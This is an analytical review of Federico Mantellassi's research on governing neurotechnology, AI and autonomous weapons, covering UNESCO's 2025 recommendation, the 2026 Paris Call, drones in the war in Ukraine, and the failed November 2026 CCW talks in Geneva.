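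Coordination has drawbacks that the 2023 paper leaves out. Each link to talks on AI or bioweapons adds delegations and disputes, and a small country may have two or three diplomats in Geneva to cover them all. The same authors want poorer countries to have a real say, but requiring everything to be discussed together makes that harder.

### Companies in the room

Chavarriaga and colleagues argue for bringing companies into the process because businesses carry out about 70% of research and development in OECD countries and, they say, have been slower than public laboratories to adopt ethical recommendations. However, the 70% covers research of every kind, not just neurotechnology. The evidence on slow adoption comes from a 2019 OECD working paper and a 2021 article. These can show little about how companies responded over time to the OECD recommendation, which was adopted in December 2019.

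The authors doubt that companies can regulate themselves, because harm to society "does not translate well" into the concerns of shareholders. Writing alone two months earlier, in GCSP's *Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), Mantellassi criticized technology companies more harshly, calling them unaccountable and unrepresentative. He wrote that their access to personal data had given them unprecedented power over social and political life, including influence during elections.

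The paper doesn't directly explain how a process can depend on companies that its designers trust so little. It attributes the poor uptake both to companies putting profit first and to recommendations that are too vague for an engineer to apply. If vagueness is the main problem, companies should help with the drafting, because they know what their devices record and which safeguards are feasible. But if the main problem is profit, they will use their role in the drafting to keep the rules vague.

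Medical regulation offers a model for relying on companies without letting them make the decisions. The manufacturer of a brain implant runs the trials and supplies the evidence, and a public authority decides whether the implant may be sold. Chile's bill would have extended this process to consumer devices, which would be reasonable for a device that stimulates the brain but a heavy burden for a meditation headband. International rule-making could divide the work in a similar way, with companies advising on technical standards and governments deciding which uses to allow.

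Scientists are supposed to balance the companies, and Mantellassi's work on the Polymath Initiative rests on the hope that scientists can explain technology to governments. But the two groups sometimes overlap. At UNIDIR's 2025 conference, one of the four experts on the state of the technology held posts at both MIT and Google, and another worked for IBM. Counting scientists and companies as independent voices can therefore overstate how balanced a panel is, although industry ties don't make the experts' advice wrong, and few people without industry experience know the devices as well.

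### The fear of falling behind

The main obstacle to all of this is that states may relax their safeguards for fear of falling behind. Mantellassi made that argument about AI in GCSP's *The challenges of artificial intelligence* (2022), and in April 2023 he and his co-authors applied it to neurotechnology. They wrote that major military powers may refuse to give up its most disruptive uses, which would "dilute most international governance efforts". The brief on cognitive warfare made a similar argument about manipulation that August, and in 2025 Mantellassi and Madziwa described a possible "enhancement race", in which each state tries to improve its soldiers faster than the others.

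He never tests the argument against a case in which a state relaxed a particular rule for this reason. The argument is still plausible, and if it is right, anyone calling for an inclusive process needs to answer it. The 2023 paper says that rivalry "should not lead to a downgrading of ethical standards" but doesn't explain how to prevent this.

Whether talks can help depends on what the rivals want. Suppose two states are deciding whether to keep strict safety rules for brain implants. If each prefers to keep them as long as the other does, and would relax them only out of fear that the other will, an open process can help a lot, because meetings, shared monitoring and published research plans all reduce that fear. But if each prefers to relax its rules whatever the other does, because it values a military advantage more than safer research, more meetings won't change its choice. As with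 subversion, only a real prospect of being caught and punished would change it.

Civilian neurotechnology mostly looks like the first case. A government gains little from letting its companies sell unsafe headbands, and a common standard makes exports easier. Military uses look more like the second. The authors recommend one global process for the whole field, but it would probably work much better for civilian uses than for military ones.

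Adding more countries doesn't solve the military problem, since most of them have no advanced programme to restrain. But they can refuse to buy devices that fall short of a standard, and they can make it embarrassing for a large state to stand alone. Grand-Clément and colleagues recommend helping smaller states take part, and suggest that governments voluntarily report neurotechnology research that could have military value. Reporting at least addresses the fear, though states with a lot to hide have little reason to volunteer.

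### Rival models of digital government

Competition also affects which rules states want. Mantellassi described Chinese and American models of digital governance in 2022. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* points out that the EU also exports its own model, built on fundamental rights. The AI Act is part of that export because foreign companies must follow it to sell in Europe.

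His February 2023 article blurs the division between democracies and autocracies. He defines digital authoritarianism loosely, as a state's use of digital technology for social control, repression and surveillance and to strengthen its rule. He writes that much of the technology comes from the West, and that France, Germany, Japan and the United States both sell and use it. He also corrects his earlier account of China's social credit system, writing that smaller versions exist in some cities but that people often mistake them for a single high-tech national system.

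He ends that article by asking the international community to ensure that digital technologies advance democratic norms. Two months later, he and his co-authors asked for a process open to the whole world. The two demands are hard to reconcile, because a process that includes authoritarian governments can't easily start with the aim of spreading democracy. He has not said which demand should take priority.

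### What UNESCO agreed in 2025

UNESCO's members adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in Samarkand in November 2025, the closest thing so far to the process the 2023 paper called for. According to a brochure by three national commissions for UNESCO, all 194 member states negotiated the text word by word, after several rounds of consultation with other interested groups.

The content is more specific than anything in the 2023 paper. Companies should normally need a person's explicit consent, or another legal basis, to collect brain data. Employers should consult workers before introducing neurotechnology and let them refuse or stop using it. Healthy children should not use it to improve their performance. States should also prevent its use for social control or to enforce political conformity. Governments with very different political systems accepted this last point,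 so an inclusive process can produce more than minimal commitments, at least on paper.

The recommendation also deals with convergence. It covers eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance when somebody uses them to infer a person's mental state, even if no device touches the brain. Smedley (2025) reports that the work was closely tied to UNESCO's earlier work on AI ethics.

But UNESCO's framework is soft law. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that it addresses companies and research organisations as well as states, but legally binds none of them. That may be why agreement on social control was possible. Grand-Clément and colleagues add that no international effort on neurotechnology has yet dealt with its military applications, where the race argument applies most strongly. The United States, a leading developer of neurotechnology,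 announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Whether the text matters can be judged from national laws, but one year is too short to do so.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security took nearly the opposite approach. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, together with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

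Mantellassi has no documented position on the Call. The assessment below applies criteria that he and his co-authors wrote for neurotechnology in their 2023 paper, but they did not make this assessment themselves.

The Call does well on company participation because companies made promises in their own name, whereas UNESCO consulted outsiders but left the decision to states. Shared alerts would also serve the paper's first recommendation, because governments would learn about failures that only the developer can see. But the Call is too vague. The paper criticizes principles that are too loose for companies to apply, and the Call's phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outsiders may test its models.

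The Call falls furthest short on global reach. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Call leaves out the two main rivals in AI and some of the signatories' strongest competitors. By Mantellassi's reasoning about races, their absence would discourage the companies that did sign from promising much. If OpenAI or Anthropic held back a model after a bad test, it would lose customers to Google, and nothing in the Call would make Google wait too.

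## Military use and the spread of technology to armed groups

Restraint is even harder to agree on when the technology is a weapon. Writing alone for GCSP in April 2022, Mantellassi reduced the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack human targets without further human action, to three questions: whether people can reliably predict what the weapon will do, explain afterwards why it did it, and hold somebody legally responsible if it goes wrong. Machine learning makes all of this harder, because a system that learns from experience can act in ways nobody programmed. He added that biased training data could lead a weapon to mistake civilians for combatants.

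The same weapon can pass one of these tests and fail another. A landmine's workings are easy to explain, but the soldier who lays it can't predict who will step on it. An image-recognition system might identify tanks reliably in thousands of trials even though nobody knows which features it relies on. Mantellassi doesn't say whether a weapon has to pass all three tests. If predictability were enough, an army could demonstrate it through testing, but a strict requirement for explanations could rule out much of today's machine learning.

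Mantellassi also writes of a "relative legal vacuum", which overstates the problem. The general rules of international humanitarian law apply, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check that a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. The gap is narrower, in that no treaty sets how much control a person must keep.

Mantellassi reports that some people fear autonomous weapons will favour offensive postures, tempt states to strike first and set off arms races, but he doesn't explain how. The usual argument is that attacks could happen so fast that a government that waits to confirm one may lose its own weapons before it can use them. This worry has more substance than the similar one about cognitive warfare, because a physical first strike can disarm the other side.

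Mantellassi reports that many countries and organisations wanted an outright ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2022, but he does not call for one himself. He closes by calling for law on AI in general. He also does not endorse a ban in his 2024 study of Ukraine with Rickli or his 2025 primer with Madziwa.

In their 2023 book chapter on military AI, Rickli and Mantellassi sort expert opinion into three camps. Enthusiasts expect AI to transform war, pragmatists expect more limited change, and deniers consider AI too immature and unreliable for combat. A year later, Rickli and Mantellassi's own reading of the war in Ukraine was close to the pragmatists' view.

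### What the war in Ukraine showed

In *The War in Ukraine*, Rickli and Mantellassi review the first two years of Russia's full-scale invasion. Drones made the biggest difference. They partly made up for Ukraine's shortage of shells when Russia could fire up to five times as many, and by one estimate Ukrainian forces used them to identify 86% of their targets. Many of the drones were camera models that volunteers bought and modified. The number of companies making drones in Ukraine rose from seven before the war to as many as 200 by early 2024. Ukraine had no working navy, so its engineers built explosive boats from parts that seem to have included a jet-ski engine and a Starlink satellite antenna. Ukraine reportedly used missiles and these boats to destroy 40% of Russia's naval tonnage in the Black Sea.

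The same study contains plenty of evidence against a drone revolution. A typical drone survived three to six flights. Attacks with drones steered through an onboard camera succeeded between 10% and 80% of the time, depending on the pilot. Artillery still caused over 70% of casualties, but that figure is out of date. By 2025, most Ukrainian and Western estimates attributed more casualties to drones than to artillery.

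AI helped most with finding targets. An application called GIS Arta combined data from drones, phones and rangefinders and sent each target to the best-placed gun. This cut the time from request to shot almost tenfold. But soldiers reportedly had to upload much of the battlefield data by hand, and commanders and front-line units often had different information about the same fight.

Autonomy spread because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, which makes a drone that can finish the attack by itself more useful. Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise 64 types of Russian military objects, and it has reportedly attacked without an operator when jamming broke the link. Rickli and Mantellassi concede that outsiders can hardly check how autonomous such a weapon is, but they infer that in an intense war, battlefield pressure is stronger than the ethical and normative pressure against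 autonomous weapons. They expect other countries to speed up their own programmes if the weapons prove useful and no international rules are introduced.

This is the closest Mantellassi comes to evidence for his argument about competition, because it shows a specific pressure (jamming) weakening a specific safeguard (an operator's control). But he and Rickli don't cite a rule that either army dropped.

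Their main finding is that technology did not decide the war's course on its own. In September 2022 Ukraine surprised exhausted, thinly spread Russian troops near Kharkiv and retook about 6,000 square kilometres. In 2023 it attacked a 130-kilometre line of minefields and trenches held by experienced troops. Within two weeks it lost up to 20% of the equipment it had committed, and the offensive failed. Ukraine still had its drones and targeting software, but Russia had adapted, and many of the new Ukrainian brigades had only five weeks of training.

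So much changed between the two offensives that the comparison can't isolate the effect of technology. It does support the paper's more modest point that drones worked best in "permissive" environments, where the enemy had poor air defences, little jamming and bad tactics.

### Companies and volunteers

Private companies took part directly in the war in Ukraine. Microsoft helped repel Russian cyberattacks in the first weeks, and Starlink impressed the Pentagon by how quickly it patched its system after an attack. The data-analysis company Palantir reportedly offered its software for free. Its chief executive claimed it did "most of the targeting" in Ukraine, which Rickli and Mantellassi call difficult to verify.

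Ukraine's government also called on hackers everywhere to attack Russian targets. The resulting "IT Army" had a Telegram channel with up to 300,000 users, though far fewer probably took part. The Ukrainian authorities housed its core team. The group defaced the website of the gas company Gazprom and blocked Russian rail-booking services.

Rickli and Mantellassi call it surrogacy when a state hands part of the fighting to somebody else. This makes the state's role easier to deny, but the state gives up some control, including over escalation. Wagner, the private force that took Bakhmut for Russia, is a more dramatic example of this loss of control than any they give for hackers, because part of it mutinied in 2023, which they mention only in passing.

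They also ask, but don't answer, whether a volunteer who disrupts Russian military communications from a third country becomes a legitimate target. Under IHL, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but lawyers disagree about which hacking counts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published eight rules for civilian hackers and four obligations for the states that should restrain them.

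### Cheap weapons and armed groups

Rickli and Mantellassi infer that armies will buy more and more civilian technology, which will make companies and hobbyists more important in war. They also expect drones to become more expensive, because better jamming will force manufacturers to add more advanced electronics. They propose no controls, but their evidence is relevant to anyone who wants them.

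Stopping sales of the finished product achieves little. DJI, the Chinese company that made many of the camera drones used in the war in Ukraine, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept using its drones. Components are no easier to control when they include civilian goods such as jet-ski engines.

A service such as a satellite link is easier to control than an object because the company providing it can switch it off. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, said in February 2023 that it had limited Ukraine's use of the network to steer drones. This control gives one company a say in how a country defends itself. It also depends on drones needing the link, so it would weaken as jamming encourages the use of autonomous drones.

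Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, years before Ukraine did so on a large scale. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell (2022) warned that open-source AI and light onboard processors would let armed groups turn camera drones into autonomous weapons. He argued that once somebody has adapted the software, it will inevitably spread around the world.

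The war in Ukraine supports the first part of that warning, because engineers there did much of what he described. But they had support from a government and a drone industry, and a constant supply of battlefield data. A small group could copy such software but might not be able to keep it working against new defences.

The Ukraine study is more reassuring about armies than about armed groups. Drones can't seize and hold ground, which limits their use to an army, but a terrorist group may not want to hold any. Most civilian places also have no jammers or air defences, so they are permissive environments in the study's sense, and a group could kill many people there with cheap drones even if it could never win a war with them.

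The nearest legal model is Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. Nicolini (2026), in *AI Weapons and Global Security*, examines the resolution's limits for weapons that use AI. A similar resolution could require states to make it a crime to build or supply autonomous weapons for armed groups. It would be much harder to enforce, because image-recognition software is widely available, unlike enriched uranium. Police would probably do better to watch for the explosive, which has fewer civilian buyers than any other part of an armed drone.

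### Connecting soldiers to machines

Neurotechnology is much further from battlefield use than drones. Mantellassi and Madziwa attribute military interest in it mainly to the need for speed. Soldiers have to handle more sensors, data and machines, and some experts already regard the human as the slowest part of the system. A direct link to the brain might help people keep up. Armies also want to use neurotechnology to treat their wounded, which is the application closest to practical use.

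| Possible military use | Technology | How mature it is, according to Mantellassi and Madziwa |
|---|---|---|
| Treating trauma, controlling artificial limbs | Brain stimulation, brain-computer interfaces | Close to civilian medicine, where paralysed patients already use computers by thought |
| Steering drones and other uncrewed vehicles | Brain-computer interfaces | One of the most probable military uses, with control of swarms expected soon |
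| Faster training, better concentration | Brain stimulation, brain-computer interfaces | Under research |
| Spotting fatigue or strain in combat | Brain imaging | Too expensive and hard to carry for now |
| Detecting lies in interrogation | Brain imaging | Possible, on the strength of laboratory studies |
| Silent communication between soldiers | Brain-to-brain interfaces | Proof of concept |
| Commanders influencing a soldier's behaviour | Brain implants | Among the most speculative |

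Mantellassi and Madziwa map eight kinds of risk, of which the loss of human control is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. A soldier might direct a group of drones through an interface that also sends signals back to the brain. When the software flags a vehicle as hostile, the soldier feels sure of it and approves the attack. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that a soldier in this position may be unable to tell the machine's input from their own thoughts. Although a human made the decision, the 2022 question about responsibility then becomes harder to answer than with an ordinary autonomous weapon, where investigators at least know that the operator didn't choose the target.

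Connected devices can also be hacked. Researchers have shown that attackers could steal data from brain-computer interfaces or feed them false signals, which could make the user move unintentionally. An attack might injure a soldier who is no longer fighting. A soldier's own army could use the devices to monitor their mental state, and recruits who have to obey orders would find it hard to refuse an implant. Nobody knows much about how people would cope when the army removed the enhancement at the end of their service.

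Mantellassi and Madziwa's treatment of armed groups is thin. They call the spread of neurotechnology to terrorists and organised criminals "a possibility" because companies are selling more of it, but they give no example of a group that has tried to use it. It's hard to see how a terrorist would use a headband that measures concentration. Criminals could more plausibly steal the brain data of people who wear one, which would take only ordinary hacking skills.

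### More cautious than in 2023

The 2025 primer uses more careful language than the work from 2023. Mantellassi had written about "brain hacking" in 2022, but he and Madziwa drop the term because people use it for breaking into a device, influencing somebody's behaviour and even self-improvement. They point out that an attacker who breaks into a device hacks a computer, not a brain. They also avoid the term "neuroweapons" and describe the threat from such weapons as speculative. In the 2023 brief on cognitive warfare, Mantellassi and his co-authors expected barriers to manipulation to become "negligible". In 2025, he and Madziwa wrote only that neural data could make influence campaigns more targeted and "potentially" more effective.

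The primer also proposes more modest remedies than the 2023 paper with Chavarriaga, which called for a global process covering the whole field. It describes new processes for military neurotechnology as "premature for now". This isn't quite a retreat, because UNESCO had nearly finished its work on civilian ethics by then and the primer deals with disarmament.

Mantellassi and Madziwa aren't consistently cautious. They describe military neurotechnology as in its infancy but also expect soldiers to control swarms of drones by thought "in the near future", citing a single handbook chapter for the forecast. Relying on a 2009 report, they also write that brain scans allow armies to detect quick learners and people who tolerate lack of sleep. A laboratory finding about groups of volunteers wouldn't justify sorting individual recruits.

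It's also unclear whether this caution came from Mantellassi, his new co-author or his new employer, a UN institute that needs the trust of governments and so has reasons to avoid alarming forecasts.

### Four places to start

Mantellassi and Madziwa list four areas where neurotechnology may overlap with arms control. They consider export controls the most urgent because consumer devices are spreading before military ones. Governments would have to decide which devices or components to restrict without delaying medical treatment. The US Department of Commerce has asked companies for their views on export controls for brain-computer interfaces, and the EU is working on its own controls.

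Such controls make more sense against rival armies than against armed groups. A brain implant needs a surgical team, which few armed groups have, and simple headbands are already widely sold.

The second area is cybersecurity, where the authors found that nobody had yet looked at neurotechnology as a matter of international security. The third is the UN talks on LAWS, which are about how much control a human should keep. If a badly written treaty only required a person to approve each attack, the soldier using a brain-computer interface in the example above would meet the requirement without exercising much judgement.

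The last area is the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, which are already broad enough to cover a drug or toxin used to impair the brain. A device that did the same with magnetic pulses might fall outside both, and states would then have to decide whether it was a weapon.

Voluntary reporting of military research, suggested in UNIDIR's 2025 conference report, would also help officials decide which components to control. The conference speakers, including those on the panel Mantellassi moderated, expressed their own views. But the primer cites earlier work by two of his panellists, Lubell on the law of armed conflict and Afina on human control, so their published arguments shaped his.

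### The talks in Geneva and New York

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, international talks on military AI covered only lethal autonomous weapon systems until late 2024. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, adopted its first resolution on military AI more broadly. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) found that the CCW was still the leading forum but that newer processes were becoming more important.

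In August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called for a binding treaty to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and weapons that target people (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). The first prohibition would make one of Mantellassi's three questions a legal test. The second is simpler to apply because it depends on what the weapon is built to attack. A drone like the Saker Scout might be legal under both if it hunted only vehicles and did so predictably, so the treaty would be much narrower than a ban on autonomy.

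The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next about autonomous weapons. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate it within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the talks failed just before five in the morning on 21 November after Russia objected. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

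The talks will continue, however. The experts may keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Three days after the conference ended, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the Security Council, where Russia also has a veto, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

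Mantellassi has no documented position on the outcome. In 2024, he and Rickli predicted that autonomy would keep spreading while the talks struggled, and so far they have been right.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one without Russia, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, though both made the weapons harder to justify in public. In 2025, with war close by, five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Their withdrawal supports Mantellassi's argument about competitive pressure better than any evidence he has offered.
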